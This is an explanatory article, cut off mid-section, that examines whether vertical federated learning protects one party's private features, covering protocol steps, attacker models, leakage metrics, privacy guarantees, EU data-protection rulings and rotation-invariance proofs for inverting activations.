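# Does vertical federated learning protect private features? A comparison with centralised training and gradient sharing

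## What is vertical federated learning, and what would it mean for it to protect features?

Vertical federated learning trains one machine learning model on facts that several organisations hold about the same people, without any organisation handing over its raw records. Google introduced federated learning in 2016 to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards while people's typing stayed on their phones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, extended the idea to organisations because privacy law and commercial rivalry keep useful data apart. They distinguished a horizontal form from a vertical one, according to how the data are divided among the parties. The Chinese online bank WeBank uses the vertical form with an invoice agency to model the financial risk of business customers, according to Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*.

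A bank and an online shop may have customers in common. The bank knows these customers' incomes and debts, and which of them defaulted on a loan. The shop knows what they buy, how much they spend and how often they return goods. The bank wants to predict defaults, and the shop's data might help. In machine learning terms, the default record is the label and the other data are features. If the bank and the shop train a model together, can the bank work out what a given customer bought?

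### Three ways to divide one table

You can picture all the data as one table, with a row for each customer and a column for each fact. *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on attacks against vertical systems, describes horizontal and vertical learning as two ways of dividing this table.

In centralised training, the shop gives its columns to the bank, which joins them to its own and trains on the whole table. Yang and colleagues use this pooled model as their benchmark and say a federated model should come within some small margin of its accuracy.

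Horizontal federated learning cuts between rows. Two regional banks record the same facts about different people, and each trains on its own customers. They send gradients or model updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. (Attackers can sometimes work back from such updates to the training records, a technique known as gradient inversion.)

Vertical federated learning splits data by column, so each party holds different features. The bank and the shop first find the customers they have in common, usually with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the shared IDs and no others. Each side therefore learns which of its customers also deal with the other. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that attacks which test whether someone was in the training data are pointless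 here, because this matching already reveals it.

| | Centralised | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds what | One organisation holds every row and column | Each party holds different people, same features and labels | Each party holds different features of the same people; one party holds the labels |
| What crosses between organisations | Raw records | Gradients or model updates | Intermediate results for individual records |
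| What each party ends up with | One organisation has the model | Everyone has the whole model | Each party has its own part of the model |
| Who makes predictions | One organisation | Each party alone | All parties together |

### One training step, and then a prediction

A typical vertical system splits a neural network in two. The shop runs the lower part, its encoder, on its own columns. The bank runs the upper part, the top model, and usually an encoder for its own features. The bank is called the active party because it holds the labels. The shop is a passive party, which contributes features but has no labels. The network is split at the cut layer. The numbers an encoder outputs there for one customer are that customer's activations, also called embeddings or smashed data.

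Write x for the shop's features of one customer, x′ for the bank's features of the same customer, and y for the label. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, and *VMask* (2025), a paper on protecting labels, describe the procedure in much the same way:

1. The bank picks a customer from the aligned list and sends the ID to the shop.
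2. The shop computes the activations z = f(x; θ), where f is its encoder and θ stands for the encoder's adjustable weights. It sends z to the bank. The bank computes z′ = f′(x′) from its own columns.
3. The bank combines z and z′, for instance by adding them or placing them end to end. The top model g turns the result into a predicted probability of default, p = g(z, z′).
4. The bank compares p with y and obtains the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
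5. The bank updates its own weights to reduce L. It also computes ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the shop's activations, and sends it to the shop.
6. The shop applies the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂θ), and moves its weights a small step η against the gradient: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ.

In practice the parties do this for a batch of customers at a time and repeat it until the model stops improving.

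Suppose the shop has two features on a scale from 0 to 1: monthly spending, which is 0.8 for this customer, and the share of goods returned, which is 0.3. Its encoder is a single weighted sum with weights 0.5 and −1, so z = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The bank receives 0.1 and sends back a gradient of −0.2, meaning that a larger z would have lowered the loss. The shop multiplies −0.2 by each feature and takes a step of size 0.1, which changes the weights to 0.516 and −0.994. For the same customer, the encoder would now output about 0.115. The shop never sends the values 0.8 and 0.3, but the bank receives a number that depends on them, knows which customer it belongs to, and receives another each time that customer's record is used in training.

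The shop doesn't learn much in return. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, stress that the active party doesn't have to tell the other parties what it is predicting.

Prediction works like the first half of a training step. When someone applies for a loan, the bank sends the applicant's ID to the shop, the shop returns activations, and the top model produces a probability for each outcome. The shop has to take part in every prediction because only it can run its encoder, and the bank may pay it for each one. The bank therefore keeps receiving customer-level numbers for as long as the model is in use, including for people who were never in the training data.

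Liu and colleagues also cover logistic regression and decision trees, systems whose top part is a fixed formula with nothing to train, and active parties that have labels but no features. Some systems encrypt the exchange. Builders of the basic version promise that raw data stay where they are. This is true, but it doesn't settle what someone could compute from what the parties send each other.

### Split learning, where researchers tested many of the attacks

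Much of the evidence comes from split learning, a closely related method. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing a network at a cut layer so that hospitals could train with a central server without sending it patient data. In the simplest version, a radiology centre runs the layers up to the cut and the server runs the rest. In a U-shaped version, the centre also runs the last layers, so the labels stay there too. The paper also sketched a vertical version, in which a radiology centre and a pathology centre each run an encoder and the server joins the outputs. *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning* (Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) developed the vertical version further and compared several ways of merging the activations, without encryption.

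In two-party split learning, one client holds all the features and the server holds none. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a special case of vertical learning, and the message that crosses the cut is of the same kind. Two differences affect how far split learning results apply to the bank and the shop. A split learning server starts with no features of the person, whereas the bank already has income and debts, which probably help it infer spending. But split learning experiments mostly use photographs, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and an attacker can learn in advance what pictures of cars or faces tend to look like. A table of purchases has less of this regularity, so a striking image reconstruction is weaker evidence about the shop's data than it seems.

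### Who is the attacker?

"Private" needs a "from whom". Four things define an attacker in this literature: role, conduct, knowledge of the encoder, and auxiliary data.

What an attacker receives depends on its role. Kang and colleagues list three possible attacks between two parties: the passive party tries to infer the labels, the active party tries to infer the passive party's features, or the passive party tries to infer the active party's features. They consider the last impractical because the passive party receives only gradients. The main concern for feature privacy is therefore the bank, as the active party. With more than two parties, it might also collude with some of them against the rest.

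An honest-but-curious attacker, also called semi-honest or passive, follows the protocol and analyses everything it receives. The shop cannot detect this from the exchange. A malicious attacker departs from the protocol, for instance by returning doctored gradients that train the shop's encoder to reveal more. This attacker risks detection because the shop can inspect the gradients.

An attacker may know all the encoder's weights, only its architecture, or nothing about it. An intermediate case is an attacker who can query the encoder by feeding in chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. This is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because the shop would have to run its encoder on made-up customers for the bank's benefit. Yao and colleagues argue that parties would normally forbid this, and they criticise earlier attacks for relying on it.

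Auxiliary data are complete records that the attacker already holds and that resemble the private ones. The bank might have them if a few thousand people had agreed to share their shopping histories, or if it could buy a similar dataset. It can use them to train an imitation of the shop's encoder, and then a decoder that reconstructs the imitation's inputs from its outputs.

Attacks that all go by the name of feature inference or data reconstruction can differ on every one of these points. Compare the set-up in Yao and colleagues with those in Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, and Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*:

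| | Role | Conduct | Knowledge of the encoder | Auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Active party, possibly with colluding passive parties | Honest-but-curious | The full trained model | None, but feature names, types and ranges |
| Zhu and colleagues | Server in split learning | Honest-but-curious | Architecture at first, later only input and output sizes; no queries | Similar records, from as many as the client has down to 5% of that |
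| Yao and colleagues | Active party | Malicious | No access and no queries | Similar records with all features and labels |

### How to tell whether an attack has learned anything

Kang and colleagues define leakage as the gap between what the attacker knows about the private data before and after the attack. This standard is sensible because the bank can already guess a good deal about its customers' shopping without federated learning, and no protocol can prevent that. Protecting the features means that the bank learns little or nothing about an individual by taking part, beyond what it could already have worked out.

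Most papers report something simpler, the mean squared error (MSE) between the reconstructed values x̂ and the true values x. For n customers and d private features, this is

MSE = (1/nd) Σ (x̂ − x)²

with the sum running over every customer and every feature. Lower means more leakage. Researchers usually rescale features to run from 0 to 1, so that a feature in euros does not swamp one in percentages.

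Papers on images also report two other scores, and a higher value of either means more leakage. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so an MSE of 0.1 gives 10 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

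None of these measures reliably shows what a person would recognise. The survey *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked ten reconstruction attacks on image models. On a model trained on 20,000 photographs of faces, an attack called DeepDream had a lower error (MSE 0.041) than one called Revealer (0.088). DeepDream also scored better on PSNR and SSIM. Yet when judged by eye, Revealer was among the best three attacks and DeepDream was poor. This is partly because the scores compared each reconstruction with the nearest training image, and DeepDream's output matched only about 8% of the training set. Vertical learning avoids this problem because every activation comes with a customer ID, so researchers can measure the error against the right person.

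Whether an attack's MSE is low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every customer gives an MSE equal to the feature's variance, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Guessing a random number from the same range adds the variance of the guess, which doubles the MSE to 1/6, or about 0.167. An attack with an MSE of 0.12 would therefore beat random guessing by more than a quarter but do worse than guessing 0.5 every time, so it may have learned nothing about individuals.

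The gap between guessing the mean and guessing at random is wider for features whose values cluster, as spending often does. If the standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.1, guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of 0.01, while guessing at random from the whole range gives at least 0.093. Nearly any attack could have an error between those two figures.

Luo and colleagues, who published an early and much-cited attack, compared it only with random guesses, drawn either evenly from 0 to 1 or from a bell curve around 0.5. In one test on a bank marketing dataset, the attack's error was 0.1216, about half the 0.2459 from random guessing. Subtracting the variance of the guesses themselves leaves roughly 0.16 to 0.18, which is the error from answering 0.5 every time. The attack beats this too, but by a smaller margin. We can't tell from these two figures whether it also beats guessing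 each feature's own mean. Their attacker starts with no information about how the features are distributed, so it could not look the means up. But a mean describes the shop's customers as a group, and finding it does not expose any individual customer.

Guessing the mean is an easy baseline to beat. A bank with some complete example records could estimate spending from income without any messages from the shop, a method statisticians call imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared imputation with attacks on ordinary, centrally trained models. Three published or adapted attacks did worse in most settings than always guessing the most common value. For race in a census dataset, guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82% and the best attack 83%.

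Their study also shows how much the baseline depends on the data the attacker already has. They used each method to pick the 100 hospital patients it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 example records, access to the model added almost nothing: imputation was right for 62% of its picks, and an attack that inspected the model's internals was right for 64%. With only 50 records, access to the model helped much more, and the figures were 24% and 50%.

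*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, warns that average error can also understate a leak, because a modest average can conceal exact recovery of one sensitive feature. It recommends reporting results for each feature, as an improvement over a baseline. An attack might fail on thirty of the shop's columns and still get the pharmacy purchases right. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy was far higher for the features most closely correlated with the attacker's own columns and with the model's predictions.

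## Which privacy guarantees are claimed, and what do they cover?

People who call vertical federated learning private may mean any of four things. Some mean only that raw data stay where they are. Cryptographers mean that a protocol reveals nothing beyond its agreed output. Statisticians usually mean differential privacy, under which the output reveals little about any one record. Lawyers mean that the data passing between companies are anonymous, so data protection law no longer applies. A system can provide one of these guarantees without providing another, and suppliers often treat them as the same.

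| Promise | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data stay local | A copy of the shop's table at the bank, which someone could steal or reuse | Anything the bank can compute from the messages it receives |
| Nothing beyond the agreed output | Learning anything extra from the messages exchanged along the way | Anything the bank can work out from the output and its own data |
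| Little about any one record | Results that depend heavily on one customer's record | Facts about customers as a group, and individual facts too if epsilon is large |
| Legally anonymous | Any realistic chance of recognising a person in the data | Conclusions about groups, and recognition by better techniques later on |

Cryptographers define this guarantee by comparison with an ideal case in which the bank and the shop both give their data to someone they trust, who computes the agreed result, announces it and forgets everything else. A real protocol is secure if the bank could have made up everything it saw during the exchange using only its own data and the result, because it then learns nothing more from the messages. The definition doesn't limit what the result itself reveals. If the two companies agree to compute what a customer owes them in total, and the answer is €5,000, a bank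 that is owed €3,000 can work out that the customer owes the shop €2,000, even though the protocol is secure.

Differential privacy limits the output itself. Take a randomised procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one customer's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A claim of differential privacy means little without the value of epsilon. One customer's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely when epsilon is 0.1, but up to about 148 times as likely when epsilon is 5.

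This definition suits a statistic or a model computed from many people, whereas each activation describes one customer. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that it fits poorly because the parties already learn who takes part when they match records, and the encoder needs each record's own gradient, so they can't average or shuffle the messages first. A company can still add noise to each activation separately, but hiding one person's data without combining it with other people's usually takes far more noise.

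### What the builders of real systems promise

FATE is WeBank's open-source platform, which companies use in finance, health and recommendation. By 2021 its community included more than 300 companies. FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial* promises that raw data stay local, saying that several parties can train a model without sharing their actual data.

In *FATE*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021) assume that the parties are honest but curious, and claim that parties who exchange encrypted intermediate results during vertical training learn only their final output. That output includes each party's own model parameters and gradients, so the guarantee does not cover whatever a party can infer from those gradients. They also claim "lossless" accuracy, meaning the same accuracy as centralised training, because the computation is the same apart from the encryption. The method therefore adds no protective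 noise, and the finished model's predictions depend on individual records as much as a centrally trained model's would.

Users of neural networks in FATE 2.0 can choose between two kinds of protection, SSHE and FedPass. SSHE aims at the cryptographic promise by combining homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. FedPass uses secret values called passports to scramble what the network computes. FATE's *Hetero NN* says that without the passports it is "extremely difficult" to infer inputs from outputs. That is a prediction about how attackers will fare rather than one of the four promises, and it holds only until someone builds a better attack. Users may still prefer FedPass because it trains almost as fast as an unprotected network, while the SSHE layer doesn't work with graphics processors.

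MindSpore's *Vertical Federated-Feature Protection Based on Information Obfuscation*, written by Huawei's developers, says that sharing only intermediate features meets the requirement that original data won't leak. But in the next paragraph it acknowledges that an attacker can reconstruct the original data from those features, and it offers a defence that rounds activations to single bits and randomly flips some of them.

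Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, makes more cautious claims about its framework, SecretFlow. SecretFlow's *SplitRec*, which covers recommendation systems, lists possible leakage from intermediate data among the main challenges. SecretFlow's *Security* provides feature inference and label inference attacks that users can run. A company will probably learn more by running these attacks on its own model than from any of the assurances above.

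Other suppliers make vaguer promises. Intel's *Accelerating Secure Compute for the FATE Framework* says that such training "does not compromise privacy and security" and that nobody has to disclose raw data. The second claim may well be true, but it doesn't establish the first. XFL's developers say that their framework lets users train models jointly "legally and compliantly", and they point to encryption and differential privacy. Software can help, but whether the training is lawful also depends on why the companies use the data and what they have told their customers.

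### Matching customers reveals who they are

If the bank and the shop find their shared customers by comparing phone numbers scrambled with a standard hash function, the bank could work out the shop's whole list by hashing every possible phone number.

Private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they share without reading the rest of each other's lists. *PSI based on ECDH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a draft specification from Ant Group, describes a common version. Each company turns every ID into a point on an elliptic curve and masks the point with a secret key. It sends the masked points to the other company, which adds its own mask. The order of the masks makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up as the same doubly masked point. Neither company can remove the other's mask to read the remaining entries.

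In the worked example in FATE's *Intersection*, party A has customers u1, u2, u3 and u4, and party B has u1, u2, u3 and u5. Both learn that they share the first three, and A never learns that u5 exists. But A does learn that u4 isn't a customer of B, because u4 didn't match. The protocol therefore hides strangers from A while giving it a yes or no about every person on its own list. (FATE also has a "raw" mode, in which one party sends its IDs to the other, with hashing as an option. A company that buys "intersection" should check which mode it is getting.)

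Whether a person is on both parties' lists may be the most sensitive fact in the collaboration. If the shop were a gambling site, a debt adviser or an addiction clinic, the bank would learn which of its customers use it before anyone had trained a model. A curious bank could also add people to its list to check whether they use the shop. The cryptographic guarantee doesn't prevent this, because its definition takes each party's input as given. Five of the six protocols in SecretFlow's *Private Set Intersection(PSI)* assume semi-honest parties.

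The bank and the shop continue to match customer IDs after training. Whenever the bank sends an ID for a prediction, the shop can guess that its customer with that ID wants to borrow money.

Some variants reveal less. FATE can report only the number of shared customers, which helps two companies decide whether a project is worthwhile but doesn't let them train. It also has a "left join" option that pads the data by keeping every ID on one party's list and filling in entries for those without a match. If the bank couldn't tell filled-in rows from real ones, it wouldn't know who had matched, although the shop would still know which rows it had filled in. For a bank with 100,000 customers, 20,000 of whom use the shop, padding means training on five times as many rows, four-fifths of which contain no real shop data.

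SecretFlow's sixth protocol is differentially private. Such protocols generally drop some true matches and add false ones, so that being on the list doesn't prove a customer is a real match. In a simple version, the list gives each bank customer's true status with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. Of the 20,000 real matches, 15,000 would appear on the list, along with 20,000 of the 80,000 customers who have never used the shop. The bank would still learn something, because a listed customer would have a 43% chance of using the shop, compared with 20% for customers in general.

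### Are activations personal data?

Anonymous data fall outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so companies have a good reason to claim that their data are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out how to test such claims in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it adopted for consultation in July. The test has two parts: whether the information relates to a person, and whether someone has identified that person or could do so by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answers can differ from one recipient to another. If the person has already been identified, the information isn't anonymous, regardless of which means are likely to be used in future.

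The shop computes activations from a customer's purchases. The bank receives them with the customer's ID and uses them to decide whether to lend to that customer. Applying the EDPB's general rule to activations is an inference, but the rule seems to leave little doubt that they are personal data for the bank, even if nobody could reconstruct a single purchase from them.

If an outsider obtained activations without the IDs, the EDPB would ask whether the outsider could isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about that person. It warns that re-identification is more likely to succeed when data consist of individual records with many precise values, and activations usually do. Removing the IDs wouldn't help a contractor who analyses the activations for the bank, because the EDPB judges a contractor's data from the client's perspective. A recipient's contractual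 promise not to re-identify anyone wouldn't be enough either, because the EDPB accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures.

The shop would have to tell its customers that the bank will receive their data, even if the activations were anonymous for the bank. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people about the recipients of their data if the data are personal for that organisation when it collects them. These rules don't prohibit vertical learning, but the companies need a legal basis for it and have to respect their customers' rights.

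Regulators have said more about gradients and model weights than about activations. In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) warn against assuming that exchanged data or finished models are anonymous. They want organisations to assess, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the parties exchange. They expect reconstruction from gradients and weights to be difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible. This is less reassuring for activations because each describes one known customer, whereas a gradient or weight update usually combines many people's records.

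The Spanish agency was more confident in an earlier blog post. AEPD's *Federated Learning* (2023) described hospitals that train together vertically, and said that nobody can re-identify the patients because the outputs of the hospitals' local networks are not the original data. This doesn't follow, because a transformed record still relates to a particular patient, and the hospitals in the example have already matched their patients to line up the records.

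The EDPB also requires a case-by-case assessment of trained models, under an opinion from December 2024. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, the assessment covers the risks that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them by querying it. No company in a vertical system has the whole model, but the bank queries it with every loan application.

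The European Commission has proposed revising the definition of personal data in line with *EDPS v SRB*. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed "marked unease" about the proposal in February 2026.

### Labels can leak in the other direction

The gradients the bank returns can also reveal its labels. Li and colleagues consider an advertiser that knows who bought a product and a media platform that doesn't. The gradient for each user is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, and because the model is usually less sure about buyers, their gradients tend to be longer. In a test on advertising data, ranking users by gradient length alone gave a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, reported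 close to 100% accuracy from grouping similar gradients. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, found that this kind of gradient attack did very badly even on simple images of digits. They also call the success of attacks that use activations largely an illusion, arguing that such attacks work only when the labels match natural groups in the features. When they changed the task from naming a digit to saying whether it was odd or even, one attack still got about 85% of the labels right. They report this as a fall from 85.5% to 17.0% because they rescaled the scores to keep chance at 10%, which makes 20% a perfect score on a two-way task. Their evidence is better for photographs of house numbers, where the same attack was already weak, at 20.5%, and fell to chance. Attacks on gradients from the network's final outputs were virtually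 unaffected. As a defence, they move the cut layer earlier, so that the passive party runs fewer layers. On the house numbers, a shift of three layers reduced the attack's accuracy from 73% to 20.5%. This may protect the bank's labels but leave the shop's private features more exposed, because fewer layers then separate the shop's raw columns from what the bank receives. The rest of the discussion concerns those features.

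## Can activations be inverted by someone who knows nothing about the features?

If the bank knows nothing about the shop's features, it cannot work them out from the activations of a simple encoder. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* by showing that infinitely many customer tables would produce the same activations. But a real bank always knows something about the features, and the same researchers recovered some features perfectly knowing only that each was a yes-or-no answer.

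### Why rotated data give the same activations

Their encoder is a single layer of weighted sums. Write x for the column of d features that the shop holds on one customer, and W for the table of weights, with one row for each of the k outputs. The shop sends z = Wx. The bank adds weighted sums of its own features and runs the rest of the network, so the cut comes before any nonlinear function. It then returns the gradient g = ∂L/∂z, and the shop updates its weights:

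W ← W − η g xᵀ

Here g xᵀ is the table whose entry for output i and feature j is gᵢ × xⱼ. This is the chain rule from before, applied to all the weights at once.

Suppose a second shop's customers have the features Ux instead of x. The d-by-d table U rotates points about the origin, or reflects them, without changing any length or angle. Its transpose Uᵀ reverses this, so UᵀU = I, the table that changes nothing. The second shop starts with the weights WUᵀ.

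1. The second shop's first activations are (WUᵀ)(Ux) = W(UᵀU)x = Wx, the same as the first shop's.
2. The bank has received the same numbers, so it returns the same gradient g.
3. The second shop's weights become WUᵀ − η g (Ux)ᵀ = (W − η g xᵀ)Uᵀ, which is the first shop's new table followed by the same Uᵀ.
4. The activations therefore match again for the next customer, and at every later step.

Any attack can only use what the bank sees, which is the same in both cases, so it would give the same answer for both shops even though their data differ. With two or more features, there are infinitely many rotations, and so infinitely many tables that the bank can't tell apart.

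In this example, a customer has x = (1, 2), and there are three outputs and a 90-degree rotation. The bank returns g = (1, 0, −1), and the step size η is 0.1.

| | Real shop | Imaginary shop |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Rows of weights | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) |
| Activations | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Rows of weights after one step | (0.9, −0.2), (0, 1), (1.1, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.9), (−1, 0), (−1.2, 1.1) |
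| Activations for the same customer | (0.5, 2, 3.5) | (0.5, 2, 3.5) |

If the first feature were monthly spending, a bank that knew this could reject the imaginary shop, because spending can't be −2. The theorem covers only a bank that knows nothing about the features.

The proof shows that both shops are possible. Whether they are equally likely depends on how the shop chooses its starting weights. If it draws them from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the rotated weights are as likely as the real ones. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) uses the same fact to show that training from such weights treats all rotations of the data alike. If the shop draws each weight uniformly from a fixed range, some rotations put weights outside that range, and a bank that knew how the weights were drawn could rule those rotations out.

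### Malicious banks and known weights

Step 2 of the proof doesn't require g to be a true gradient. A malicious bank could send any numbers it liked, but it would have to choose them based on what it had already seen. Since it would have seen the same thing from both shops, it would send them the same numbers and still be unable to tell them apart.

*Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for split learning, where the server has only the labels. Its first lemma extends the rotation argument to batches of records. The paper also shows that the argument still holds if the encoder adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to each output.

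Their second lemma is about a stronger attacker, a malicious server that also knows the client's starting weights. Against an ordinary client, this server may not need to be malicious. If there are at least as many outputs as features, and the weights have no redundancy, it can solve Wx = z for the features x as soon as it receives the first activations z. Semenov and colleagues therefore have the client multiply its data by a secret, fixed rotation before the first layer. The server can then recover the rotated records, but can't tell which rotation the client used. The rotation should have little effect on accuracy, because it is equivalent to choosing different starting weights. They also state a corollary for an honest server that knows the first layer, which holds only if the client has applied the secret rotation.

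A third lemma covers deeper encoders that end in a linear layer. The server can at best reconstruct the values entering that layer up to a rotation. This result is weaker than it may sound, because an attacker could learn to map activations directly to features without reconstructing those values. Semenov and colleagues acknowledge that published attacks on images often succeed.

They suspect that convolutional layers are the reason. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, but a rotation would mix pixels from all over it, and no convolutional layer has weights that could undo this. So the imaginary second shop can't exist for most rotations, and the proof fails. This explanation fits their experiments, in which two known attacks worked on convolutional encoders but failed on fully connected ones.

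### The proof fails for Adam

Ye and colleagues claimed that their theorem extends to the gradient descent variants momentum, RMSprop and Adam, because the updates depend only on past gradients. Semenov and colleagues showed that this is wrong for RMSprop and Adam. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless repeat the claim in the journal version of the original paper, *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*.

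Momentum adds up past gradients with fixed multipliers, so rotating the gradients before summing them gives the same result as rotating the sum. Adam and RMSprop also divide each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A rotation mixes the weights together, so rotating before this division gives a different result from rotating after it.

The difference shows up in the first step. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) points out that Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradients, so each weight moves up or down by about η. The first output in the example has weights (1, 0) and a gradient of 1. Adam changes the weights to (0.9, −0.1), and the output falls from 1 to 0.7. The 90-degree rotation still gives 0.7, because it only swaps the two features and flips a sign. But a clockwise rotation of about 53 degrees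 gives features (2.2, 0.4) and weights (0.6, −0.8). These also produce an output of 1 at first, but after Adam's step the weights are (0.5, −0.9) and the output is 0.74, so the bank could tell this shop from the real one.

The symmetry still holds under Adam for rotations and reflections that only reorder the features and flip their signs, according to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*. There are 8 of these for two features and about 3.7 billion for ten, compared with infinitely many rotations. A bank that knew nothing about the features therefore still couldn't tell which column was which. A company that trains with Adam can't cite the theorem as it stands as proof of safety, but that doesn't mean a working attack exists, and neither paper presents one that exploits the difference.

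Semenov and colleagues also argue that Adam should reach the same final loss on rotated data if the loss function meets certain conditions. They give an example that doesn't meet them, in which a 45-degree rotation leaves Adam stuck at a worse solution. A client can use these results to judge how much accuracy it might lose by rotating its data. They don't show whether rotation protects privacy, because the server sees the activations at every step, not just the final result.

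### What a rotation cannot hide

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the theorem does not protect anything that depends only on them. The bank can often calculate these lengths and angles, as the derivation below shows. The derivation is not in either paper, and it assumes plain gradient descent on one record at a time, with a step size that the bank knows.

The inner product of two customers' records, x·y, is the sum of their feature-by-feature products. The inner product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A record's inner product with itself is its squared length.

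Suppose a customer with features x comes up at step a and again at step b. At each step s in between, the shop's weights change by −η gₛ xₛᵀ, where xₛ is the record used at that step. The two sets of activations therefore differ by

z_b − z_a = −η Σ gₛ (xₛ·x), with the sum running from s = a to s = b − 1.

The bank knows both sets of activations and the step size, and it computed every gradient itself. The only unknowns are the inner products, one for each step. If the gradients are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution. In the example, the activations went from (1, 2, 3) to (0.5, 2, 3.5), a change of (−0.5, 0, 0.5). This equals −0.1 × (1, 0, −1) × 5, so the bank learns that the customer's squared length is 5. That is correct for (1, 2), but (−2, 1) has the same squared length.

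Linear independence requires the gap between the two appearances to be no more than k steps. In ordinary training, a customer comes up once in each pass through the data, so the gap could be tens of thousands of steps, while k might be 100. A bank that chooses the order of customers could make one reappear within k steps.

The bank could also wait until training ends and the weights stop changing. If k is at least d and the weight matrix has full rank, the bank can then reduce each customer's activations to d numbers y = Px, where P is an unknown d-by-d matrix that is the same for every customer. Every inner product xₛ·x then equals yₛᵀSy, where S = (PPᵀ)⁻¹. For ten features, S has only 55 distinct entries, and the bank can try to solve for them using its training records, however far apart the repeat appearances were. If the gradients varied enough between appearances, ten suitable customers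 would be enough to determine all 55.

A malicious server has a shorter route. Semenov and colleagues write X for the table with one customer per row, G₁, G₂ and so on for the fake gradients, and γ for the step size. When the client trains on all its customers at once, its activations are

H = XUW₁ − γ XXᵀ(G₁ + G₂ + …)

XXᵀ contains the inner product between every pair of customers and does not depend on the secret rotation U. The server could send a gradient of 1 for one customer in one output and 0 everywhere else, which would shift each customer's next activation in that output by −γ times their inner product with the chosen customer.

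Inner products alone let the bank see which customers shop alike, because the squared distance between two customers' feature vectors x and y is x·x − 2x·y + y·y. If the distance is zero and the bank knows what one of them bought, it knows what the other bought too.

Knowing d linearly independent records in full removes the remaining uncertainty. Suppose there are two features, and the bank knows that one customer's record is (1, 1) and another's is (2, 0). A third customer's record has inner products of 3 and 2 with these. If the third record is (u, v), then u + v = 3 and 2u = 2, so it must be (1, 2). With ten features, the bank would need ten known customers, whom it might find among its own staff.

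*Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) studies the same problem for organisations that rotate a dataset before publishing it. It confirms that an attacker with enough independent known records can recover the rest exactly, and shows that an attack can also succeed with fewer. On a real dataset with 16 features, four known records let an attacker estimate an unknown one to within 7%, with a probability above 0.8. That attacker first had to match the known people to their rotated records, a step the bank can skip because every activation comes with a customer ID. The paper also describes an earlier attack that uses a separate sample from the same population instead of known records. The attacker finds the directions in which the sample varies most and aligns them with those of the rotated data.

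### Recovering yes-or-no features

Ye and colleagues built an attack that needs neither known customers nor gradients. It relies on some features having only two possible values, such as married or unmarried.

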